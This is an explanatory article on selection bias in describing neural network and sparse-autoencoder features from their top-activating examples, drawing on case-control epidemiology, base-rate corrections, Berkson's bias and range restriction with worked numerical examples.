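# Selection bias in explaining neural network features from their most strongly activating examples

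## How features are explained from examples, and how a case-control study works

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate values. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those values represent. One common method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, pick out the inputs for which a particular value was highest, and describe what those inputs have in common.

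Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when the examples someone studies differ from the population that the conclusion is about. Explaining a feature from only its most strongly activating inputs invites this error, because the researcher has chosen those inputs by the activation that needs explaining. Medical researchers have long worked with samples chosen in a similar way. In a case-control study, they select people because they have or lack a disease, then compare what those people were exposed to beforehand. Epidemiologists have worked out which conclusions such a sample can support and how to correct for the way it was selected. Much of that knowledge applies to neural networks, though some of it needs adapting.

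### Features and activations

A *feature* is any single number inside a network whose meaning somebody wants to know, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" just as broadly, for any function that takes the network's input and returns one number. The simplest feature is a neuron, one of the network's basic computing elements. A weighted combination of neurons, which researchers call a direction in activation space, is also a feature.

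Single neurons are hard to explain because most of them respond to several quite different kinds of input. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that is trained to reproduce a larger model's internal state. Its encoder converts that state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from the list. Each entry in the list is a feature, which researchers hope will correspond to one recognisable concept. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs of roughly 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were nonzero at a time. They report that a typical SAE feature activates on fewer than one in ten thousand text passages.

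### The explanation pipeline

For years, people examined the examples themselves. In work on image networks, researchers showed human raters the pictures that activated a neuron most and asked whether a proposed description fitted them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model, GPT-4, to both write and check the descriptions. OpenAI, where they worked, released a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. Later researchers, including Paulo and colleagues, applied versions of the same procedure to SAE features.

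1. **Record activations.** They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, and stored the activation of every feature. For one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 30% of the features in a layer activated 200 times or fewer in all that text, and half of those never activated.

2. **Pick examples.** For each feature they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it was active. The most obvious rule is to take the passages with the highest activation, the *top examples*. Other rules draw at random from all activating passages, or take some from each tenth of the range of activation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, combined two rules: they took the ten top examples and added five more, drawn with a preference for high activation.

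3. **Write a description.** An *explainer*, in this case the language model Llama 3.1 70B, received the passages with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, along with an instruction to describe concisely what the passages shared. For one feature the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's description was of prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often implying a return or reversal. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200.

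4. **Test the description.** A *scorer*, usually another language model, receives the description and tries to predict the feature's behaviour on further passages. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and judges which of them activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall on the tokens that activate the feature.

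The explainer in this pipeline received only passages that activate the feature. Non-activating passages were used only in the last step, when Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. Half of the test passages therefore activated the feature, compared with fewer than one in ten thousand in ordinary text. Epidemiologists use a similar arrangement in case-control studies.

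### The case-control study

In England and Wales, the number of deaths that doctors attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The two main suspected causes were polluted air and tobacco. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, investigated both using interviews with patients in 20 London hospitals. For each lung-cancer patient, the interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and five-year age group and, where possible, in the same hospital at about the same time. All but 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had been smokers, compared with all but 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

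Lung cancer is the *outcome* in this study and smoking is the *exposure*. The men with lung cancer are the *cases*, and those without cancer are the *controls*. Doll and Hill sampled on the outcome, meaning they chose men by whether they had lung cancer and only then asked about smoking. The usual summary of such data is the *odds ratio*, the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. For these men it is about 14. The odds ratio measures how strongly exposure and disease are associated, not a smoker's risk of falling ill.

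Case-control studies suit rare outcomes. Doll and Hill cite a death rate from lung cancer of 10.6 per 100,000 men in the late 1930s. At that rate, following 100,000 men for a year would reveal about eleven deaths. By recruiting patients in hospitals, Doll and Hill gathered 709 men and women with lung cancer in about a year and a half. Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, advise thinking of a case-control study as a shortcut through an imaginary follow-up study. The investigators take the cases that have already accumulated in a population and use a sample of the same population to represent everyone else.

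That population is the *source population*, and most of the difficulty lies in drawing controls from it properly. Bashir, Botelho and colleagues (2026) write in *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* that controls should show how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases, and that investigators must select them without regard to exposure. Godina, Jacob and Ganguli (2022) warn in *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* that if controls differ systematically from cases in something besides the disease, a study may miss a real association or find one that does not exist.

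Doll and Hill encountered a mild form of the problem. More of their lung-cancer patients than of their controls lived outside London, because people with cancer travelled to the capital for treatment at special centres. The two groups therefore came from slightly different populations. When Doll and Hill compared only the 98 lung-cancer patients and 98 controls from district hospitals, which had no such centres, the difference in residence disappeared and the association with smoking remained.

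Even with well-chosen controls, an association can mislead because of *confounding*. Rodríguez-Ramírez and Kim (2022), in *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, describe this as a mixing of effects, in which a researcher tries to relate an exposure to an outcome but at least partly measures the effect of a third factor. Bashir and colleagues give the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease well without causing it, because smoking stains the fingers and also damages the gums. Doll and Hill matched on age and sex, which prevents those two factors from confounding the result, but other factors still can. They also acknowledged that smoking and lung cancer would be associated if both were effects of a common cause.

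### Matching the two designs

The table pairs the parts of a case-control study with the parts of the explanation pipeline. The pairing is an analogy, and it is justified only if it proves useful.

| Case-control term | Doll and Hill's study | Explaining a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lung cancer | Activation of the feature |
| Exposure | Smoking | Presence of a concept in the input |
| Cases | Patients with lung cancer | Top examples |
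| Controls | Patients without cancer | Comparison examples, with low or zero activation |
| Source population | People whom the same hospitals would have admitted | The whole collection of inputs (the corpus) |
| Measuring the exposure | An interview | A person or language model reading the input |
| Possible confounder | Age | Another property that tends to accompany the concept, such as topic or style |

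Activation corresponds to the outcome because the network computes it from the input. Doll and Hill had to consider whether lung cancer might lead people to smoke, but an activation cannot change the stored text that produced it. Confounding is still as much of a threat. If passages about retreat in a given corpus are mostly about war, an explainer cannot tell from the top examples alone which of the two the feature responds to.

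The closest medical equivalent is the *nested* case-control study, in which investigators draw both cases and controls from a group of people they have already enrolled and followed. Bashir and colleagues recommend it where data are easy to collect or store but expensive to analyse, as with frozen blood samples that need a costly laboratory test. A corpus with recorded activations is similar, because the activations are easy to collect but judging whether each passage contains the concept takes a lot of work.

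Explaining features differs from a case-control study in several ways, some of which help the researcher. Doll and Hill never had a complete list of lung-cancer cases, and their interviewers missed 408 of the 2,140 eligible cancer patients, mostly because the patients had gone home, were too ill or had died. A researcher who has run a network over a corpus knows the outcome for every input in it. The researcher also wrote the rule for selecting examples, so can calculate each input's chance of selection. Several corrections depend on knowing these chances, which hospital researchers seldom do.

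Complete records can also make sampling unnecessary. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* notes that once investigators have all the data in a set of health records, a case-control design offers limited benefit over other designs. Similarly, if the proposed concept is the presence of a certain word, a simple program can check every passage in the corpus. The case-control comparison matters for concepts that a reader has to judge, such as sarcasm or an implied threat.

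A harder difference is that the explainer of a feature starts without a named exposure. Doll and Hill had a fixed questionnaire and knew before the first interview that they would ask about smoking. The explainer has to come up with an exposure by reading the cases, and a few dozen passages will share many properties, some of them by chance. This also rules out a standard safeguard. Rodríguez-Ramírez and Kim advise that the people who collect data on exposure should not know who is a case or, failing that, should not know the main hypothesis. An explainer has to be told which passages activated the feature, because its task is to find what they share. A scorer doing detection does not need this information, so the description can still be tested blind.

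Doll and Hill also had trouble blinding their interviewers, who knew the site of the cancer for all but 61 of 1,732 patients. But the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer, and the smoking habits of these patients did not differ significantly from those of the other patients without the disease. If the interviewers' expectations had inflated the smoking histories, these 209 histories should have resembled those of the lung-cancer patients. *Hard negatives*, inputs that resemble a feature's top examples but don't activate it, offer a similar check on a description.

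Experiments are also far easier to run on networks than on people. Researchers can't ethically assign people to smoke for twenty years, but anyone with access to a network can write two sentences that differ only in whether they contain the concept and compare the activations.

Finally, investigators usually treat a disease as present or absent, while a feature's activation comes in degrees. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count every example with activation above zero as a case, or only the few with the highest activation. Reading only the top examples is like studying a disease only in its most severe patients. The findings may be right for those patients but wrong for the many with a milder form.

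### Recall, precision and specificity

A finished description is in effect a rule for predicting when the feature activates, and in 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed evaluating it as a classifier. To do this, researchers determine whether each input activates the feature above a chosen cut-off and whether it contains the concept that the description names. Three proportions then measure how well these two judgments agree.

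- *Recall* is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, or P(concept | active).
- *Precision* is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the feature, or P(active | concept).
- *Specificity* is the share of non-activating inputs that lack the concept, or P(no concept | not active).

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the first two with a made-up neuron that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. The same pictures also give the specificity of each candidate description.

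| Description | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so precision is needed to separate "pet" from "animal". Recall is needed to separate "pet" from "dog", because every dog activates the neuron. Descriptions of text features can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, with high recall and low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall.

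The literature uses "sensitivity" for both recall and precision. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it identifies. Paulo and colleagues use the word in the sense that matches recall, with the description as the test and activation as the illness. Tian and colleagues reverse the roles, treating the feature as the test and the concept as the thing to detect. Their "feature sensitivity" is the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. This is precision, P(active | concept), except that they measure it by having a language model generate the similar texts, without ever writing the concept down.

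## What a sample chosen by activation can and cannot tell

Recall, precision and specificity are all ratios of counts from the same two-by-two table, which sorts inputs by whether they activate the feature and whether they contain the concept. Sampling by activation changes the table's proportions, and simple algebra shows which ratios stay the same and which change drastically.

A hypothetical feature is active on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 contexts (short passages of text) in a corpus. Legal text makes up 900 of those 1,000 contexts. The corpus contains 10,000 legal contexts in total.

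| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 900 (*a*) | 9,100 (*b*) | 10,000 |
| Other text | 100 (*c*) | 989,900 (*d*) | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The description "fires on legal text" has a recall of 900/1,000, or 0.90, because most of the text that activates the feature is legal. Its specificity is 989,900/999,000, or 0.991. Its precision is only 900/10,000, or 0.09, because 91% of legal text does not activate the feature. A feature like this might respond to something narrower, such as the citation of a statute, which is common in some legal documents and occasionally appears in news reports.

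### Which ratios stay the same

Nobody is likely to sort the whole corpus into legal and other text, because that would mean reading a million passages. Suppose the researcher instead draws 100 active contexts and 100 inactive ones at random and reads those. Each active context has a 1 in 10 chance of selection (call it *s*₁) and each inactive context has a 1 in 9,990 chance (*s*₀). Averaged over many such draws, the sample looks like this:

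| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | *a·s*₁ = 90 | *b·s*₀ = 0.91 |
| Other text | *c·s*₁ = 10 | *d·s*₀ = 99.09 |

Recall uses only the active column. Sampling multiplies both counts in that column by *s*₁, which therefore cancels:

recall = *a·s*₁ / (*a·s*₁ + *c·s*₁) = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 0.90

Specificity uses only the inactive column, and *s*₀ cancels in the same way. Precision uses the row for legal text, which takes one count from each column:

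apparent precision = *a·s*₁ / (*a·s*₁ + *b·s*₀) = 90 / 90.91 = 0.99

The sampling rates do not cancel here. The researcher has kept a tenth of the legal contexts that activate the feature but only about a ten-thousandth of the legal contexts that don't, so the sample leaves out almost all the evidence against the description "fires on legal text". A reader of the 200 passages finds about 90 legal ones that activate the feature and perhaps one that doesn't, so the description looks right.

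*Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024) notes that a case-control study usually cannot estimate incidence, the rate at which new cases occur. In Doll and Hill's one-to-one comparison, for example, 51% of the 1,269 male smokers had lung cancer, but readers are unlikely to mistake that figure for a smoker's risk of the disease. It is easier to mistake a feature's frequency in a selected sample for its overall frequency, because few people have any prior sense of how often it should activate.

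### Putting the base rate back

To recover precision, the researcher needs the base rate of activation. If π is the share of contexts on which the feature is active, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

With recall and specificity fixed at the values above, precision falls steeply as the feature becomes rarer.

| Share of contexts that activate the feature | Precision |
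|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the balanced sample) | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example corpus) | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

Many SAE features have a base rate like the one in the bottom row. At that rate, a description with a recall of 0.90 reaches a precision of 0.50 only if the concept appears in at most about 9 of every 100,000 inactive contexts. A researcher cannot use a hundred comparison examples to distinguish a concept that rare from one a hundred times as common, because either may well be absent from all of them.

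Political scientists face the same problem when they study wars, which are rare among the pairs of countries that might fight. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, suggest getting the base rate from a census or from a random sample in which researchers record only the outcome. For a feature, researchers can compute the base rate from the activations they have already recorded.

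Rearranging the same quantities gives a quick check that needs no comparison examples. Precision equals recall multiplied by the number of active contexts and divided by the number of contexts containing the concept, here 0.90 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.09. Recall cannot exceed 1, so if a feature is active on 1,000 contexts, a description naming a concept that occurs in 10,000 can't have a precision above 0.1. Even a rough estimate of how common legal text is in the corpus would show that the description is too broad.

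### The odds ratio

The odds ratio draws on all four cells, and each sampling rate appears once above the line and once below it:

odds ratio = (*a·s*₁ × *d·s*₀) / (*b·s*₀ × *c·s*₁) = *ad* / *bc* ≈ 979

The odds ratio is the same in the corpus and in the balanced sample, and would be the same in a sample with ten times as many inactive contexts. This is why epidemiologists report odds ratios from case-control studies.

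When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the *risk ratio*, which compares probabilities instead of odds. More and colleagues count an outcome as rare when it affects fewer than about 10% of people. In the example, the feature activates on legal text with probability 0.09 and on other text with probability about 0.0001, a risk ratio of 891.

A researcher who draws comparison examples from the whole corpus, without first removing the active contexts, will get the risk ratio exactly. The odds of legal text are 9 to 1 among the active contexts and 1 to 99 in the corpus, so the ratio is 9 × 99, or 891. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, point out that when a disease is very rare, it hardly matters whether the controls are drawn from the whole population or only from people without the disease.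 The same is true of a rare feature, because a random draw of 100 contexts from this corpus has less than a one in ten chance of including an active one.

An odds ratio of 979 for "fires on legal text" measures only how much legal text raises the odds of activation. Those odds are about 1 in 10,000 for other text, so they are still only about 1 in 10 for legal text. More and colleagues make a similar point with an invented community where pollution raises deaths around birth from 0.11% to 0.44%. The risk ratio is 4, but the absolute increase is a third of a percentage point. They recommend relative measures for judging how strong an association is and absolute measures for judging its effect on a population. Someone who wants to use a feature to detect legal text needs the absolute figure.

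Scores that combine only recall and specificity share this weakness. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is about 0.945 for the legal-text description in both the corpus and the sample, so sampling doesn't distort it. But it barely changes when a description of a rare feature becomes too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this by adding to a neuron's correct concept labels an equal number on randomly chosen inputs. Balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for 54% of real neurons, on average across their settings, while the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, fell by that much for 99.8%.

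In a separate analysis of idealised neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues traced most such failures to rare activation. For example, if a feature is active on 1,000 contexts in a million and a description matches all of them plus 1,000 inactive ones, its precision is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect description. Its specificity is still 0.999, because the false matches are a small fraction of the 999,000 inactive contexts, and its balanced accuracy is 0.9995.

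### Logistic regression and the intercept

A two-by-two table handles one concept that is either present or absent. Researchers who want to compare several candidate concepts at once, or a concept that comes in degrees, can use *logistic regression*. It models the natural logarithm of the odds of activation as a sum of contributions. With legal text as the only concept, the model is:

ln(odds of activation) = β₀ + β₁*x*

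where *x* is 1 for legal text and 0 for other text. The intercept β₀ is the log odds of activation for other text, and β₁ is the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the full corpus β₀ is −9.20 and β₁ is 6.89.

Sampling by activation multiplies the odds by *s*₁/*s*₀, which is 999 here, whatever the context contains. This adds 6.91 to the log odds for both legal and other text, so only the intercept changes. In the balanced sample, the intercept is −2.29 and the coefficient is still 6.89.

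Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that this holds for a range of case-control designs. Investigators can fit the ordinary model as if they had followed people forward in time, and still obtain valid odds ratios along with the usual large-sample measures of their uncertainty. To correct the intercept, King and Zeng give the formula:

β₀ = β₀\* − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*)) ]

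Here β₀\* is the intercept fitted to the sample, τ is the share of active contexts in the source population (written π above) and *ȳ* is their share in the sample. With τ at 0.001 and *ȳ* at 0.5, the expression in square brackets equals 999, and the corrected intercept is −2.29 − 6.91 = −9.20. For legal text, the corrected model gives log odds of −9.20 + 6.89 = −2.31, or a probability of 0.09. Without the correction, the log odds are about 4.6 and the probability is 0.99.

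King and Zeng used data on international conflict to show how much work such sampling can save. The data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They argue that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with little effect on their conclusions. Scholars who concentrated on wars had long drawn criticism for selecting on the outcome, while others drew criticism for analysing masses of crude data about unrelated countries. King and Zeng thought both sides were partly right, because the rare events provide most of the information but a researcher still needs a random sample of non-events and a correction.

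The argument applies well to features. Reading mostly active contexts is a sensible use of effort, provided the researcher also reads a random sample of inactive ones and corrects for the base rate. But the intercept correction depends on the model having the right form and the right explanatory variables, which is a hard condition to meet when the variables are concepts that an explainer has guessed from a few dozen passages.

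### Reweighting, and why a hundred controls are too few

King and Zeng also describe a correction that relies less on having the right model. The researcher weights each sampled context by one divided by its chance of selection. Gustafson and McCandless compare this to adding copies of people who were unlikely to enter a study and removing copies of people who were very likely to. In the example, each active context gets a weight of 10 and each inactive context a weight of 9,990.

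Applying the weights to the average sample recovers the corpus counts. The 90 legal contexts that activate the feature count as 900, and the 0.91 that do not activate it count as 9,100, so precision is 900/10,000, or 0.09.

No actual sample contains 0.91 of a legal context, though. It contains none, or one, or two, and each of them stands for 9,990 contexts in the corpus. If 90 of the 100 active contexts are legal, the estimate depends on the controls as follows:

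| Legal contexts among 100 controls | Probability | Weighted estimate of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 3 or more | 0.06 | 0.03 or less |

In four samples out of ten, the researcher applies the correct weights and still concludes that legal text always activates the feature. The weighted counts are right on average, but precision is a ratio of counts, so its estimates can still be biased, and here they average about 0.44. King and Zeng describe their weighted estimator as *consistent*, which means that it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Consistency doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from a sample with 100 controls.

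The intercept correction doesn't solve this problem, because with a single yes-or-no concept it gives exactly the same estimates of precision as the weights do. When no control contains legal text, the sample odds ratio is infinite and ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate of the coefficient. The odds ratio is unstable even when it is finite. With two legal controls it is 441, less than half the true figure. Sampling by activation leaves the odds ratio unchanged in principle, but a small sample may estimate it very badly.

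The estimate of recall is much steadier. Among 100 randomly chosen active contexts, the number containing legal text will usually be within a few of 90. Too few controls contain the concept, and reading more active contexts does not add any.

King and Zeng's rule of thumb is that researchers will seldom want more than two to five times as many non-events as events. With 500 controls, the upper end of that range, the chance of finding no legal text falls to about 1%, but the average sample still has fewer than five legal controls. With 1,000 controls, the average is about nine, and roughly three-quarters of samples give a precision between 0.07 and 0.13. Those estimates are close enough to reject the explanation "fires on legal text", but they require reading ten inactive contexts for every active one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a design that matched the accuracy of uniform sampling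 with about 30 times fewer labelled examples.

### Two assumptions that practice breaks

Everything so far assumes that all active contexts have the same chance of selection whether or not they contain legal text, and that the same is true of all inactive contexts. King and Zeng state this as a requirement to choose at random, or take everything, within each outcome group. If selection also depends on the concept, the sampling rates no longer cancel. Each of the four cells then has its own rate, and the odds ratio in the sample becomes:

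sample odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*s*ₐ × *s*_d) / (*s*_b × *s*_c)

where each *s* is the selection rate for the cell with that letter. The extra factor equals 1 when the rates depend only on activation. It can also equal 1 when they depend on the concept too, as long as the preference for legal text is equally strong, as a ratio, among active and inactive contexts.

Comparison examples often fail this test. If half of a researcher's 100 hard negatives are legal text, the apparent specificity falls from 0.991 to 0.5 and the odds ratio from 979 to 9, although the feature has not changed. Hard negatives can still be useful, but the specificity and odds ratio calculated from them do not describe the corpus.

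The cases are usually not a random sample either. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored detection on randomly drawn negatives, which satisfies the assumption about controls, but used top-activating sequences as the positives. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used five of each neuron's 20 most strongly activating samples to write one set of explanations, and five others from the same 20 to score them. If legal text produces the strongest activations of the example feature, all 100 top examples could be legal text. Recall would then appear to be 1 instead of 0.90, because the sample would include none of the 100 non-legal contexts that activate the feature.

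If a feature is active in 1,000 contexts and the sample takes only the 100 with the highest activations, the other 900 have no chance of selection. Weighting each example by the inverse of its selection probability can't correct the resulting bias, because the weight is undefined when that probability is zero.

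## False patterns that come from keeping only the strongest activations

Reading only the top examples can inflate recall, and it can also suggest patterns that do not exist in the corpus. This is clearest in invented examples, because we know what an invented feature responds to.

### Two concepts that look like one

Suppose a feature responds to mentions of weather and to mentions of money. Each concept appears in 10,000 of the 1,000,000 contexts in a corpus and adds 1 to the activation. The two are independent, so 1% of the contexts that mention weather also mention money.

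| Context mentions | Number of contexts | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and money | 100 | 2 |
| Weather only | 9,900 | 1 |
| Money only | 9,900 | 1 |
| Neither | 980,100 | 0 |

The top 20 examples all come from the first row. An explainer who read these passages about storm damage, crop insurance and heating bills might well conclude that the feature responds to the cost of bad weather. Even the more literal description "weather and money together" has a recall of only 100/19,900, or 0.5%, although its precision is 1 because every context that mentions both activates the feature. The correct description, "weather or money", has a precision and recall of 1.

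A different feature, one that activated only when both concepts were present, could have exactly the same top 20 passages, and looking at the next 80 would not distinguish the two features either. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) raise the same difficulty for image networks in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. A set of strongly activating pictures may not show whether a neuron recognises planes in general or only planes in the sky.

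Real activations aren't limited to the values 1 and 2, but the effect persists even with considerable noise. If the activation on each active context varied randomly around its value in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about half of the top 20 contexts would still mention both concepts, roughly a hundred times the share among all active contexts.

Features that add concepts together are also plausible, since a neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) described each neuron in an image network as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its full range of activations. They then used these descriptions to predict activations on new images. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared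 with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods that all concentrate on the strongest activations. Some of that gap probably comes from allowing up to ten concepts instead of one short description, so it doesn't measure the effect of sampling alone.

### Unrelated concepts that look like alternatives

Reading every active context would remove the false conjunction but introduce another false pattern. Of the 19,900 active contexts, 9,900 do not mention weather. All of those mention money, because otherwise the feature would not have activated. Of the 10,000 that do mention weather, only 1% mention money. In the whole corpus, money appears in 1% of contexts whether or not they mention weather. The correlation between the two concepts is 0 in the corpus and −0.99 among the active contexts.

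Activation here is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Selecting on a collider makes its causes look related when they are not. This effect is also called Berkson's bias, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients. If a hospital admits people for either of two unrelated illnesses, a patient who lacks the first must have the second. A doctor who sees only these patients could think that each illness protects against the other.

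"Weather or money" is still the right description of when the feature activates. But from the active contexts alone, a researcher might wrongly infer that the feature marks two ends of a single scale, or that texts about one subject tend to avoid the other. Selection can even reverse a real association. Suppose 1,000 contexts mentioned both concepts, ten times as many as chance would produce. Across the whole corpus, money would appear in 10% of contexts that mention weather and in 0.9% of the rest. Among active contexts, it would appear in 10% of those that mention weather and in all of the rest.

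Adding inactive contexts for comparison doesn't solve the problem. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive contexts from the original corpus, money would appear in about 1% of the contexts that mention weather and a third of those that don't. Sampling by activation preserves the odds ratio between a concept and activation, but not the association between two concepts. To find out whether two concepts tend to occur together, a researcher can count them in a random sample of the whole corpus or apply sampling weights.

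### Common meanings that disappear

A feature can also have two meanings that never appear together. Suppose a feature activates at about 2 on 9,900 contexts about football and at about 10 on 100 contexts about chess. An explainer who reads the top 40 examples sees only chess. The description "chess" is true of those examples but covers only 1% of the contexts that activate the feature.

Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron of this kind in ResNet-50. They divided its activations into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum and recorded which kinds of image fell into each. High activations came from images of snow and skiing, and lower ones from images of dogs and similar animals. The earlier methods described only the top activations, so they missed the dogs. Another neuron in the same layer responded to birds throughout its range, though to different types of bird at different strengths.

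La Rosa and colleagues looked for such changes more systematically in ResNet18, a smaller network trained to recognise scenes, using images in which people had labelled objects, parts and colours. They grouped each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for the combination of up to three labels that best matched the image regions producing activations in each range. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

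La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. The two percentages are hard to compare directly because a neuron with five sets of labels has more chances to include an unrelated concept than a neuron with one, and because La Rosa and colleagues call the judgments subjective. The remaining 15% or so responded to related concepts in every range, so top examples may not be misleading for every neuron.

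Often a feature's meaning broadens at lower activations without changing completely. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such feature in a model that sorts news stories. Its highest activations fall on text about nuclear weapons, such as "the building of atomic bombs", while lower ones seem to concern international conflict more generally, including troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature has its highest activations on text about the Space Shuttle. Some of its lower activations still involve spacecraft, but one falls on the word "enterprise" in a reference to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. The first feature needs a broader description, and the description of the second may need to include the word "enterprise" as well as the Space Shuttle.

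Top examples can also hide a shortcut a network has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to identify white shapes on a black background. They arranged the training images so that squares tended to appear on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, this pattern held for about 60% of the images. The six images with the highest values for the "square" output were all large squares, with no apparent bias toward the left. The researchers also drew six images from around the point where the output changed sign. Three of these showed other shapes on the left.

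Six images is a very small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues knew the bias was there because they had created it. The result also limits how far the weather-and-money example applies. If being on the left simply added a fixed amount to the "square" output, left-hand squares should have been overrepresented among the strongest activations. Position may matter mainly when the network is unsure of the shape, in which case the effect would appear only in the middle of the activation range.

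Sampling further down the activation range can catch weaker meanings. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method called MaxAct\*, which saves a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them at random. Its success depends on how many contexts produce strong activations. For the football-and-chess feature, the saved set would contain all 100 chess contexts and 900 about football, so a draw would include one or two about chess on average. About a fifth of draws would include none, and the explainer would then miss the strong meaning. If the corpus had contained 1,000 chess contexts, all 15 examples would be about chess.

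*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes writing several descriptions for each feature. The method takes examples at several high activation percentiles, groups those with similar meanings and labels each group. This would suit a feature that responds to both snow and dogs, provided the percentiles are low enough to include examples of dogs. Researchers choose the number of groups in advance, so the method will also divide the examples of a feature that has only one meaning.

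### Comparing the two ends of the range

Some researchers compare a feature's top examples with its lowest ones. Psychologists use a similar design, in which they select people with extreme scores and analyse only them (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005, *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*). This makes real associations easier to detect, but also makes them look stronger than they are.

de Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, measured the first effect in simulations. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a behaviour and a brain measurement at least 85% of the time required scans of about 100 people chosen at random. Thirty people were enough if researchers first tested the behaviour of 180 and scanned only the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. The extra behavioural tests cost about 5% as much as the extra scans would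 have. Explaining features involves a similar imbalance of costs.

The size of the exaggeration follows from a short derivation. Let *x* be the activation and *y* the strength of some concept in the input, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the full corpus. If their correlation is *r* and the relationship is a straight line, then:

*y* = *rx* + *e*

where *e* is random scatter with variance 1 − *r*². Choosing inputs by their activation changes the spread of *x* but leaves the slope and the scatter alone. Let *u* be the standard deviation of *x* in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the corpus, a quantity that *Direct Selection*, an online chapter on statistics, calls the *u*-ratio. The variance of *y* in the sample is then *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of *x*, divided by that of *y*, so the correlation in the sample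 is:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If activations follow a normal distribution, keeping only the top and bottom 5% gives a *u* of about 2.10, while keeping only the top 5% gives 0.37.

| Correlation in the corpus | Top and bottom 5% | Top 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

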